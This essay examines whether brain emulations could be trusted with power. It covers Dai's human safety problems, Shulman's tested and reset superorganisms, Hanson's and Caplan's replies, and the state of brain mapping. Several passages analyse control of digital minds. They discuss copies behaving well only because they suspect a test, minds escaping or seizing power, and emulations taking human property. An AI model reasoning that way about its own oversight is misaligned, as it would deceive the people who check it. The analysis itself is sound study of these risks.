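Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and AI safety, worries about what even decent people would do with great power, a concern Dai calls "human safety problems". A machine-learning system that works well on data like its training data can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a comparison of a human to "a really badly designed AI" that has passed tests on only a very narrow range of inputs.

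Dai mainly worries that AI, even when trying to help, could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. Applying their values might then yield essentially random answers. AI could also offer them pleasures they could not resist, or produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. An emulation might end up in this position without an AI, since a copy in command of ten thousand duplicates would face unfamiliar conditions from the start.

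Dai imagines a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May the player shut it down? Does it help to save the game first, if the player never means to resume it? What if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game? Dai doubts that gut feeling can answer these questions, because it developed in a much narrower range of situations. Leaving the game running may also be wrong, since it might use resources that could do more good elsewhere. An emulation in power would face much the same questions about its own saved states.

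One commenter thought Dai had the danger backwards, and argued that reasoning can lead people to conclude that they must kill a whole class to bring about a golden age, while they feel instinctively that so much killing is wrong. Dai came to see reasoning and instinct as checks on each other, though both can err in the same direction, and either can overrule the other. Another commenter thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seems, because explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai accepted part of this, but suggested that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults show how people can exploit weaknesses in one another's judgement.

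People can also be sincere about terrible ideals. A commenter on Wyeth's proposal described distant ancestors who were already free to worship as they chose, but left because they wanted communities where nobody was allowed to disagree. *David Althaus's Shortform* singles out malevolence and ideological fanaticism as especially dangerous, partly because fanatical ideologies forbid questioning and would plausibly survive even a long period of reflection. The extra thinking time that supporters often count among emulation's benefits might therefore not change a fanatic's mind, even over a thousand subjective years.

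Dai also regards morality as "in large part a status game" that people seldom discuss because admitting to it would lower their status. He discussed this again in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, a 2026 interview. If he is right, people hold some of their principles because others around them admire those principles. A copy that lived mostly among its own duplicates would have a different audience to impress, so its principles might change.

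Dai does not reject emulation altogether. He once proposed placing emulations in a familiar and supportive virtual environment with other people, and letting a group of them set the ultimate goals of an AI. The environment would protect them from manipulators and from situations their values could not handle. He thought that consulting them directly would take too much computing power, so the AI would usually have to learn from living people instead. In the exchange with Wyeth, he called uploading carefully selected candidates somewhat acceptable, though much scarier than the long pause in AI development that he preferred. He also warned that selecting for skill in philosophy would probably produce a group with a much higher share of atheists than the general population, and that many people would object to being ruled by such a group.

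### Three meanings of "power corrupts"

Dearnaley quotes the saying that power corrupts. People use it to make at least three different claims, with different consequences for a copy of a carefully chosen person.

The saying that power corrupts may mean that power changes people. A ruler who hears nothing but praise for ten years may end up worse than the person who took office. Careful selection offers little protection, because the selectors can examine the person only before the change. The copy would start out sound and then deteriorate, as the original might have done in the same position. Others could then restore a saved version that had never held power, a remedy no human institution has. But they would lose whatever the copy had learned in office, and they would need enough power over it to restart it against its will.

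It may mean instead that power attracts the wrong people. Dearnaley writes that a vanishingly small proportion of autocrats have been anything like aligned with the well-being of their citizens, but he concedes that autocrats are "possibly a biased sample". Some arithmetic shows how much this could explain. Let p be the proportion of people who are ruthless, and let k be how many times likelier a ruthless person is than anyone else to become an autocrat:

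share of autocrats who were already ruthless = pk ÷ (pk + 1 − p)

If one person in a hundred is ruthless, and ruthless people are 200 times as likely as others to become autocrats, then about two thirds of autocrats were ruthless before they took power, even if power changes nobody. For the share to reach 99 percent, they would have to be about 9,800 times as likely. That may not be absurd, given how few ordinary people ever try to seize a country. So we can learn little from the record of autocrats about what power would do to a reluctant woman whom others had carefully chosen. People who came to power by birth or by lot would be a fairer test.

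If power mainly attracts bad people, emulation looks more hopeful, because selectors can pass over everyone who wants the job. But ambition could still influence who volunteers for scanning and who does the selecting. Once the copies were running, those that wanted to multiply would also tend to outnumber the rest.

The saying can also mean that power frees people to do what they already wanted. Singh (2024), in *Are Your Morals Too Good to Be True?*, reports that the political psychologist Philip Tetlock calls moral commitments "pseudo-sacred", meaning that people treat them as inviolable but trade them away when they can. People often abandon these commitments once they have power and no longer rely on trust. If so, a candidate's good record is weak evidence of how her copy would use power, because she earned it while she still needed other people's trust. The copy would inherit every wish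 the original was too prudent to act on. Selectors would want to know how the candidate behaved when nobody could see or retaliate, but an ordinary life gives them few chances to find out. A candidate who wanted little for herself would pass this test, however, and her copy would have no hidden ambitions to act on once it had power.

These claims are hard to tell apart in real cases. Singh cites the historian Bonny Ibhawoh, who showed that post-colonial African dictators often began as dissidents devoted to civil liberties. Holding power may have changed them. They may have wanted to rule all along and found liberty a useful cause, or they may have believed in it until they no longer needed allies. If Dai is right, a ruler could also go wrong without any of this, in a situation that sound human values do not cover.

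### Could emulations restrain one another?

The alliance of decent emulations that Wyeth hopes for could restore the rough equality that ordinary law depends on, at least among emulations. That equality would last only while none of them pulled far ahead, and Dearnaley expects a race to do so. The alliance would also have to stop any member from quietly acquiring much more hardware than the rest.

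Even a stable balance among emulations might not protect anyone else. Rivalry between empires did little for the peoples they colonised. In Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, some biological humans live on investment income at the margins of an emulation economy. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* calls this too optimistic, because emulations that clever should be able to find a way to take that income too. They could do this while treating one another fairly.

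A different reply is that a powerful copy would have no reason to take anything, because there would be plenty for everyone. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* argues that people's selfish preferences mostly concern their own lives, and that the universe has room for people to live in very different ways. Dearnaley considers a version in which virtual dictators settle for virtual palaces full of virtual servants. He rejects it because dictators also want their near-peers to admire them and want to make other people live as the dictator thinks they should. Dictators almost never retire to the palaces they already have, partly because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely.

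Abundance would satisfy a greedy ruler better than a vain or righteous one. Only one person can be the most admired in the world, however much computing power there is, and private luxury would not satisfy a ruler who wants to reform other people's lives.

### A flawed human or an indifferent machine

Dearnaley accepts that most people have a conscience and some sense of fairness. A copied human would therefore generally be less badly misaligned than a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would use people as raw material. Supporters of emulation can admit that their candidate might become vain and overbearing, and still have good reason to prefer her to a machine that places no value on human life.

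The copied person's advantage over a machine depends on how indifferent the machine would be to human concerns. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* questions the assumption that an AI with inhuman motives would most want a world that humans would find worthless, pointing out that today's models are trained on human data. If some human concerns carry over from that data, the copied person's advantage is smaller.

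Humans can also be worse than indifferent. Althaus warns that malevolent people and fanatics may place a positive value on causing harm. An indifferent machine might kill everyone because they were in its way, whereas a fanatic might keep them alive to punish them. One of Wyeth's commenters thought that at least one living person would lovingly recreate Hell if they had the power. Giving absolute power to a copy of a randomly chosen person would probably offer a better chance of a bearable future than giving it to an indifferent machine, but it would also bring a small chance of something worse than extinction. The selectors' most urgent task would be to exclude cruel and fanatical people, which is easier than finding a perfectly good person.

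## The case that testing, selection and law can make copies trustworthy

Before giving an emulation power, people could watch it live through a thousand different crises. If it later went bad in office, they could bring back the version that took the oath. Neither is possible with a human general. Shulman built his 2010 scheme for producing trustworthy copies on these two advantages.

### From one volunteer to a police force

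Suppose a government wants ten thousand reliable police officers. It first chooses one person to copy. Shulman expects the best candidates to combine skill at the work, suitable values, and a view of personal identity that lets them accept deletion. Engineers then scan the chosen person's brain and save the emulation's state. Every copy started from that file begins with the same motives and loyalties, so what the engineers learn about one copy applies to all of them.

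Shulman would then have testers put copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations. One copy might find a bag of untraceable cash, and another might receive an order to fire on a crowd. No copy remembers another copy's test, so the testers can change one detail and run the scene again. They would also observe the software directly while a copy makes its choices.

If the results are good, the government starts ten thousand copies from the tested state, puts them to work for a short period, and then replaces them with fresh copies from the same file. This leaves little time for value drift, the gradual change in what a copy cares about.

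Resetting a copy to its saved state preserves any flaw the testers missed. It also erases what the copy has learned, so an officer who is reset every evening cannot remember a witness from the day before. For longer jobs, Shulman would take a new snapshot once a copy has learned what the job requires, and start later copies from that. But the new snapshot records a slightly different mind, which nobody has tested. Written notes from one copy to the next cause a milder form of this problem, because they can pass on a grudge as well as the facts of a case. The original tests become less informative as copies run longer and learn more about their work.

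Inspecting the software is the least developed part of the scheme. Inspectors would need to know what loyalty looks like in a brain, and copying a brain does not reveal that. They might learn a little by asking thousands of copies to lie or tell the truth and comparing their brain activity. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, suggests that emulations could read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. That might expose a lie as a copy told it, but it would help less against an ambition the copy had not yet formed.

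### Copies that accept deletion

The scheme works smoothly only if the copies cooperate, because a copy that fears deletion has a strong reason to escape. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

People could come to accept such a life for different reasons. Some philosophers hold that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and a near-identical copy might provide it. Someone who rejects that view might still care more about a cause than about staying alive. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her projects. Training could strengthen this willingness, and even a selfish emulation would have a motive to arrange that training. If emulation A is about to become B and C, and cares equally about both, A's wishes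 are best served if B and C care equally about each other.

Shulman expects competition to favour superorganisms. When anyone can copy a skilled worker, wages fall until they barely cover the rent on a computer, and a lineage with even a modest advantage can then outbid the rest for hardware. A superorganism could gain an advantage by always working from its freshest snapshot, testing teaching methods on millions of copies, and keeping its members from selling pirated copies of themselves. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them, and then either drop the ban or lose its influence.

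He also describes a war between two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. Ordinary people would see a 90 percent chance of dying, but a superorganism would see losses no worse than its daily deletions, since it could soon fill new hardware with copies.

Copies that are ready to die are easy to reset, but they also lack one of the strongest reasons to avoid a war, which counts against trusting them with weapons. Anyone selecting people willing to die a hundred million times for a cause would have to distinguish devoted public servants from fanatics, and both might give the same answers. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) add that the threat of personal punishment would not deter members of such a group, and suggest that the law might have to target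 the group's goals or its creators instead.

### Inspectors that two enemies could admit

Shulman's most original proposal is to use these copies to enforce treaties. Two hostile states might both want to ban a dangerous technology but refuse to admit each other's inspectors, who could be spies. If a different superorganism runs each government, the states can form joint teams with copies from both.

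A team of inspectors would work inside a protective program whose code anyone could read, so that neither state could tamper with it unnoticed. All the inspectors could examine the same sensory feeds, and each would have a separate way to alert the world to a violation. Their outgoing messages would be public, and too short to hide a code in. Operators would regularly restore the inspectors to earlier saved versions, so that they forgot any military secrets they had seen. More states could join until the arrangement amounted to a single world authority.

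Bostrom and Shulman later extended the idea to "treaty bots", artificial minds committed to enforcing an agreement. Rivals could build one together, but the less skilled side might miss a hidden flaw the other had planted. Instead, the less skilled side could design the mind and the more skilled side could check it, if the less skilled side could build one good enough for the job. With a copied human, the hidden flaw might be an old loyalty that the volunteer had half forgotten. Reading the code would be a poor way to find it, because nobody would have written it there.

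The method works equally well for any set of orders. Shulman notes that a government could have as many loyal copies as other residents, which would let it supervise people more closely than any state has. It could use the copies to keep people from building weapons of mass destruction, to uphold a liberal democratic constitution, or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". A tyrant's human soldiers may refuse to shoot, but reset copies would have no time to change their minds. Human tyrants eventually die, but a tyrant saved as an emulation could be restored indefinitely. A constitution that such copies enforced would also last, including any mistakes in it.

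The outcome then depends on who chooses the saved state and who may later replace it. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that societies build autonomous security forces only under the joint control of several groups, with active measures to prevent a coup. Joint control raises the ordinary political problem of dividing authority among people who do not trust one another.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that he doubts shared values are as easy to achieve as the argument assumes. He suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that engineers could install throughout a huge system with almost no effort, but values may not separate cleanly from the rest of a mind. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and the differences could be hard to find and remove.

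The history of life and of organisations supports him to some extent. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a family do, and a team shares them more closely than a nation. Successful systems often enforce loyalty on a small scale but achieve much less on a large one. Coordination also depends on many things besides values, so people who want the same result can still work together badly.

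An organisation that keeps resetting its copies to a single central version has to make do with a mind that is fairly good at everything, while its rivals employ specialists. If one copy becomes an excellent surgeon and another an excellent engineer, there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. Trying to make human minds even more loyal could also have drawbacks. Evolution and culture have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so Hanson expects any further gain in loyalty to weaken something else, such as mental agility.

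He also thinks emulations could get most of the benefits of coordination from property, contract and trade. Before being copied, an emulation could agree to the terms of the copy's life, for example that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. This would favour people who accept such deals peacefully, but accepting them is far less demanding than devotion to a superorganism. Even a superorganism would need property law to stop outsiders from robbing or enslaving its members. Once courts exist to enforce that law, using them for disputes between members as well adds little cost.

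Hanson grants that workers copied from one highly trained emulation would find it easier to agree, and that organisations might therefore grow somewhat larger than today's. But he concludes that there is "no coordinate-by-values free lunch", and sees no reason for organisations to keep growing until one runs the world.

The reply is persuasive against the forecast that superorganisms will take over the economy, but much weaker against using Shulman's methods for a few powerful posts. A treaty inspector does not need to be inventive, and a government might gladly accept some loss of mental agility to make its nuclear command predictable. Contracts also leave the original problem unsolved, because they depend on courts and police that must themselves be trustworthy.

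### A world of rival clans

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson instead expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans, each made up of one person's copies. Members trust their clan more than people now trust their families or identical twins, but the clans compete, and shifting coalitions of them may dominate the politics of firms and cities. Most of the work falls to "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and retire or end by the end of it. This world uses much of Shulman's technique, but its clans do not all share one set of values.

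Short-lived copies, or spurs, would also help the law. A police spur could search private records, report only the crimes it found, and then end, so that anything else it learned stayed private. Courts could consult archived copies to learn what a defendant had known and intended. Hanson also describes a "safe", a sealed computer that can release only one bit of information. A leader with secret grounds for a war could put a copy of herself inside with a copy of a sceptical citizen. The citizen's copy would hear the evidence and send back a yes or no.

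Some of these tools would strengthen rulers as well as restrain them. Hanson thinks strong central rule would be more feasible among emulations, because leaders could think faster and fill sensitive posts with their own spurs (copies made for short tasks). He also expects nepotism within clans of copies to be a worse problem than family nepotism is today.

The same property law would have to protect the investments of biological humans. The economist Bryan Caplan objected at Econlib (2016) that this protection would have to last through millennia of emulation history in each human year. If each generation of emulations has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, and about a hundred generations pass in a year, then

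risk per human year = 1 − (1 − 0.005)^100 ≈ 39 percent

The calculation assumes that every generation is equally likely to break the rules, which may be too pessimistic if respect for property strengthens over time. But Hanson's own estimate is hardly comforting. In a 2016 Econlib comment after a debate with Caplan, he said he had meant to give at most a 30 percent chance that emulations would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation.

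Bostrom and Shulman also worry that if wars, revolutions and expropriations happen as often as they have historically, but on digital rather than biological timescales, one human lifetime will contain an implausible number of them. They conclude that human security would require an extremely stable peace. Shulman's approach has an advantage over Hanson's here, because a police force that restarts from one saved state does not produce new generations with new ideas about who should own what.

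Caplan does not expect the seizure to happen, because he thinks people would copy humble, uncomplaining workaholics. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports that he read the research on the economics of slavery and still found no reason to think all emulations would be slaves, let alone docile ones. Caplan replied that most people, and therefore the law, would not regard emulations as human, and that humans would at first control which brains they copied. If Caplan is right, the emulations would be only as safe as their owners. A docile officer would obey an order to fire on a crowd, so a government that wanted trustworthy officers would have to look for people who sometimes refuse orders.

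### What a clean record is worth

Emulation would let testers collect far more evidence about a candidate than anyone can now. Suppose copies go through n different situations and never misbehave. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − f)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f ≈ 3 ÷ n

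After 300 clean tests, the testers can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. To be equally confident that it is below one in a million, they need three million clean tests. At an hour each, these would take one person about 342 years, but 3,000 copies working in parallel at human speed could finish in six weeks.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the situations the copies will meet at work. Running the same copy through the same scene twice will mostly produce the same answer, so repetition adds little. Passing a million tests with small bribes would not show how the copy would behave after ten years of unopposed rule.

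Testing can also help selectors choose among candidates. Imagine that 5 percent of candidates would abuse power, and that a screen catches 80 percent of them while passing 90 percent of everyone else. Among those who pass,

unsafe share = (0.05 × 0.20) ÷ (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.010 ÷ 0.865 ≈ 1.2 percent

These numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the first. If half of all candidates would abuse power, about 18 percent of those who passed the same screen would be unsafe.

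With the lower figure, the government can hire ten thousand different people who passed or make ten thousand copies of one of them. The average number of unsafe officers is the same, but the risks are very different.

| | Ten thousand separate people | Ten thousand copies of one person |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe officers | About 116 | None, or all ten thousand |
| Chance that at least one is unsafe | Almost certain | 1.2 percent |
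| Chance that all are unsafe | Practically zero | 1.2 percent |
| Chance that three guards all fail | About 1.5 in a million | Close to 1.2 percent |

Whether copies or separate people are safer depends on how many bad officers it takes to cause a disaster. If any one officer could release a deadly virus, copies are far safer, because ten thousand separate people will almost certainly include someone who would do it. A coup takes many officers, and more than 9,800 sound ones can resist the 116 bad ones, so separate people are far safer in that case.

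The last row of the table concerns guards who must all fail before harm occurs. If each fails with probability p, and for unrelated reasons, the chance that all k fail is p^k. If the guards are copies, the chance stays near p however many the government adds, though it can differ slightly because one copy may be tired or may have heard something the others have not. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an attacker with an exact copy could experiment on it until they found a psychological weakness, then exploit that weakness across the whole clan.

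Shulman's joint inspection teams would be safer than a team from one lineage. If two unrelated lineages each have the same 1.2 percent failure rate, the chance that both fail is about one in 7,500. That figure assumes they fail for different reasons, but selectors in both countries may have favoured the same kind of person, with the same blind spots.

### Why real power is so hard to test

A copy that fails a test that gives it real power would already hold that power, so testers can offer only simulated power or a small amount that they can take back. They could hand over authority in stages and watch how the copy behaves, but no earlier stage can show how it will behave once nobody can remove it.

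A virtual world could imitate a presidency better than any role-play with a living candidate, but someone would have to play the president's colleagues, rivals and flatterers. *The Age of Em* suggests that filling virtual worlds with intelligent background characters would usually be too expensive. A convincing test of ten years in office might need a large cast of other emulations, who would have to deceive the candidate for the whole ten years.

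The candidate may also guess that it is being tested. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, point out that an emulation could behave well to win its release, much as a prisoner may follow the rules without sharing the prison's aims. A copy that knows how emulations get their jobs would have good reason to suspect a test if someone suddenly offered it absolute power.

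Hanson sees some benefit in this suspicion. In his world, emulations agree to spend some time in simulations that they cannot tell from reality, so in any unusual situation they suspect a test and behave especially loyally. The effect is easy to put in numbers. Suppose a copy faces m staged opportunities for every real one and cannot tell them apart. Let G be what it would gain from a successful abuse of power, and L what it would lose if it failed a test. The abuse is worthwhile only if

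G × 1 ÷ (m + 1) > L × m ÷ (m + 1), or G > m × L

If a copy faced 999 staged opportunities to misbehave for each real one and couldn't tell them apart, it would gain from misbehaving only if the prize were worth more than 999 times the penalty. This could make even a ruthless copy behave well, so we would learn little about its character from its good behavior.

The restraint also depends on the copy having something to lose. Shulman's selectors would favour people who do not mind deletion, and for them L may be small unless failing a test would harm a cause they care about. The copy must also remain unsure whether it is being tested. A copy that really commanded an army and controlled its own servers might soon find evidence that no staged test could supply, and by then the people who could have reset it might be taking its orders.

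### What testers would owe their subjects

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) considers how people should treat emulations while nobody can be sure what they feel. BioEdge reports that he would assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he argues that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Gizmodo reports his suggestion that researchers give virtual mice virtual painkillers.

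Under the same rule, a tester who deletes a copied woman may be killing someone. Hanson expects most emulations to take a milder view and see ending a copy after a short task as choosing to forget part of their own life. On that view, a copy would lose the time it had run, so deleting one after ten years of service would be a much greater loss than deleting one after an hour. The question is urgent because the one-in-a-million standard requires three million clean tests. If testers ran each test for an hour on a fresh copy and then deleted it, they would end three million lives.

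Bradley and Saad examine such treatment through Emma, the fictional emulation averaged from thousands of brains. The company that owns her repeatedly tricks her into believing she has escaped. It gives her fake chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies, and after each bad choice it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tries again. Bradley and Saad list ten possible wrongs: wrongful creation, destruction, infliction of suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement.

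Shulman's scheme could avoid some of these problems. Emma's makers put her through millions of subjective years of confusion before she could think clearly, whereas a faithful copy of a sane volunteer would be sane from the start. If selectors disliked a volunteer's values, they could choose someone else instead of rewriting the volunteer's mind. But they would still need to deceive, watch and confine the copies, because a test reveals much less when the subject knows about it and can leave.

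A volunteer could also consent before the scan, whereas Emma could not, because nobody can get permission from a mind that does not yet exist. The volunteer might agree that her copies would face staged situations without warning, as athletes agree to drug tests without knowing the dates. Bradley and Saad argue that consent must be both informed and lasting. The volunteer was in no danger of deletion when she signed the form, and her copy might feel differently an hour before being deleted. Bostrom and Shulman add that consent offers too little protection when one unusually compliant person can be copied into an enormous exploited underclass.

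Testers could store the copies they test instead of deleting them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving early minds so that people can compensate them once strict safety measures are no longer needed. Bradley and Saad answer that backups reduce wrongful destruction but increase wrongful creation. They also ask what would stop someone from eventually destroying the backups, and they deny that kindness to one copy makes up for a wrong done to another. Storage still seems better than deletion because it at least lets a later generation make amends.

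Deleting test copies is a moral problem even if we are unsure whether they are conscious. Bradley and Saad think that, on current evidence, it would be unreasonable to give less than a 1 percent chance that Emma's interests matter as much as an ordinary human's. At 1 percent, deleting three million test copies would carry the same expected harm as deleting 30,000 beings whose interests certainly mattered that much. A government might accept that harm to prevent a catastrophe, though they note that people have often committed atrocities against outsiders for the supposed good of their own group.

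The protections that emulations most need also conflict with the scheme. Whoever controls the computer also controls the emulation, so Sandberg, quoted in Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), proposes strict privacy and legal protection or ownership of the hardware, perhaps with encryption or tamper-resistant machines. An emulation with all of these would be much safer from abuse, but nobody could inspect its mind or reset it against its will. Bostrom and Shulman's digital inspectors, who would forget everything except whether they had found a crime, could protect privacy to some extent, but using them would not settle who may restart an official who refuses.

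Chomanski doubts that a single public authority would protect emulations well, because imperfect people would run it too. He finds little solid evidence that child protection services or the ethics boards overseeing medical research achieve their aims. He would prefer to let emulations pay competing protection companies or choose among countries, so that they could leave a bad protector. This might work for emulations with an income and somewhere to go, but a test copy in a sealed laboratory has neither and may not know it is in a laboratory.

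## Whether a copy would keep the person's character, and how near the technology is

Selectors could spend years examining a volunteer, but their findings would apply to her copy only if the copying preserved her character. Every step between the living brain and the running program could lose something. A large loss, such as the loss of speech, would be obvious. Small losses are more dangerous because they are harder to notice. A copy that talked, remembered and reasoned like the volunteer, but was less patient, could be in office before anyone saw the difference.

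### What each step could lose

Technicians first pump the brain full of chemicals that lock its proteins in place and stop all activity. Stopping the activity is probably harmless in itself. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain falls electrically silent, and the patient can wake with the same memories and personality, so character must lie mostly in lasting structure. But tissue without oxygen deteriorates within minutes, so the chemicals have to reach every region quickly. Once the brain has been sliced, a team that discovers it needed another measurement may be unable to take it.

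Imaging loses more information. An electron microscope shows shapes in fine detail but, as Zanichelli and colleagues explain, reveals very little about a neuron's receptors and ion channels, which help determine how strongly a signal affects it. Expansion microscopy can recover some of this information. Technicians soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent in nappies and swell it to about twenty times its size. An ordinary light microscope can then make out synapses, and fluorescent dyes can mark particular proteins. Nobody knows how many proteins would need to be marked to make a faithful copy, but Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, warns in Asimov Press that it might be hundreds.

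A fruit fly simulation shows how details missing from a wiring map can change the way a model behaves. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned a fly's wiring map into a running network of 172,433 neurons, using the settings of an earlier published model without tuning them. The map does not show electrical synapses, which pass current directly between neurons. In a living fly, a large neuron triggers the escape jump partly through these synapses. In the model that neuron fired, but the neuron that drives the jump muscle did not fire until the researchers added the missing connection by hand. The chemical each neuron releases also had to be predicted from images by software. The prediction was wrong for two large neurons that reduce activity in the fly's centre for smell memory, so in the model they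 increase it.

Tracing adds errors of its own. The software may break one neuron into pieces or join two separate ones, so people have to check its work, which takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. Some mistakes remain after checking. In the map that Minnick and colleagues used, 4 percent of the synapses run from a neuron to itself, and the map's makers think most of these are errors. The map also shows about a fifth as many outgoing synapses for the fly's memory cells as an earlier map did.

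To turn the wiring into a working model, a team needs numbers that the map does not contain, such as how fast each neuron recovers after firing. The best way to get them is to record living neurons at work. Scientists can now follow about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second. To follow all 86 billion neurons in a human brain 200 times a second, they would have to collect data 860,000 times as fast:

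(86 billion × 200) ÷ (1 million × 20) = 860,000

A team copying a person would therefore have to estimate most of her neurons' settings from their structure and from recordings of other brains. Zanichelli and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. For the same reason, Schons expects the first human emulations to be "generic, rather than personality-preserving". Developers would fill the gaps with pooled data from many brains, so people choosing whom to copy could not rely on any one person's track record.

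Data pooled from many brains might still help to copy one particular person. If people differ mainly in their wiring, and their neurons follow much the same rules, a team could learn those rules from thousands of donors and apply them to a map of one woman's wiring. This would work less well the more her temperament depends on the chemistry of her own neurons, which genes influence.

Most current models also leave out plasticity and neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole circuits respond. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, but scientists have found 461 pairings between its signalling peptides and their receptors, and Zanichelli and colleagues know of no simulation that includes them. When researchers stimulated worm neurons one at a time, signals often travelled in ways they could not have predicted from the wiring, because some signals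 pass outside the synapses. A human copy without plasticity could not form lasting memories, and one without neuromodulators might have only one mood.

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that optimism about emulation may be misplaced. He attributes it to people combining the popular theory that the mind is a kind of computation with the success of brain mapping. He also sees merit in the view that consciousness depends on biology, but that matters less for trust than how much detail a copy needs to behave as its original did.

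### How far the work has got, from worm to human

Nobody has made a verified copy of any animal's mind, even a worm's. The table's figures come mainly from Asimov Press and from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What the models can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, in about ten individuals | About half, for minutes | Crawl and seek food |
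| Fruit fly | About 166,000, with the nerve cord | Complete, in a few individuals | Tens of thousands | Respond to sugar, groom, approach smells |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 to 140,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished | About 80 percent, roughly once a second | Hold position in moving water |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, partly checked | About a million | Imitate small pieces of cortex |
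| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, barely checked | Tiny samples, in patients | Run simplified networks with guessed wiring |

Scientists have had a wiring map of the worm C. elegans since 1986, and the limited progress in simulating it since then is a reason to doubt optimistic forecasts. One of the best models, from 2024, simulates 136 of its neurons and crawls in a realistic zigzag. Another team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. By that team's scaling results, predicting about nine times further ahead would require recordings from some 8,400 worms. Researchers can pool recordings because worms are so alike, but there is only one of each human volunteer. Even among worms of the same age and sex, 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ, and nobody knows how much that matters to behaviour.

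Researchers have made more progress with the fly. In September, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a map of a male's whole brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, which makes it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, according to Januszewski and Jain (2026) in *A connectomics milestone*. The LIMES Institute's *The complete central nervous system connectome of the fruit fly* describes a second map, from a female, as the first to connect the brain and nerve cord of one adult fly. With several maps, researchers can begin to see how wiring differs between flies.

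Among animals with backbones, brain mapping is furthest along in the young zebrafish. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (2025) covers more than 180,000 cell bodies in a single larva and adds chemical labels for over 40,000 neurons, showing whether each excites or inhibits its neighbours. For Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, teams recorded one larva's brain activity while it behaved, then mapped the wiring of the same brain, a combination that copying a mind would require. The map has about 140,000 neurons, and annotators have not finished checking it, a job that will take roughly 35 person-years.

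Mammals are far behind. The largest dense map of mouse brain covers about 0.2 percent of it. The human sample is the same size, one cubic millimetre, but a human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres:

1 mm³ ÷ 1,200,000 mm³ ≈ 0.00008 percent

Zanichelli and colleagues say in one place that the sample makes up 0.00007 percent of a human brain's volume, which is about right. In another they say 0.000001 percent, which would be right only if the brain had a volume of 100 litres. People have fully checked only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 neurons, or about one for every 800 million neurons in a human brain.

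Larger models of the human brain exist, but they are based on much poorer data. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, although MRI cannot show single neurons, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the synapses a real one has. The model had as many neurons as a human brain and some of one man's large-scale anatomy, but nothing that could have held his memories. Stanford's planned "digital twin" would not copy any one person either, so even if it succeeded completely, it would not show that scanning can preserve someone's character.

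### The fly that nobody uploaded

In March 2026 a startup called Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to pieces of banana, stopped to groom itself and ate. Its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was much more modest. The team had joined a published model of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 simplified neurons, to a published model of its body. Every 15 milliseconds the program read a few neurons that carry commands to the body and passed the result to controllers that could already make the body walk. The team chose some of these links by hand. The visual activity shown in the video was "somewhat decorative", because it had little effect on what the fly did. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing.

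Critics objected mainly to the word "uploaded". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that much the same video could have come from a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The demonstration also left out the roughly 15,000 neurons of the nerve cord that turn a command into leg movements. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, who leads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advised the company, had told it not to make the claim without "damn good evidence". Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* urges the field to agree on definitions and on measures of success.

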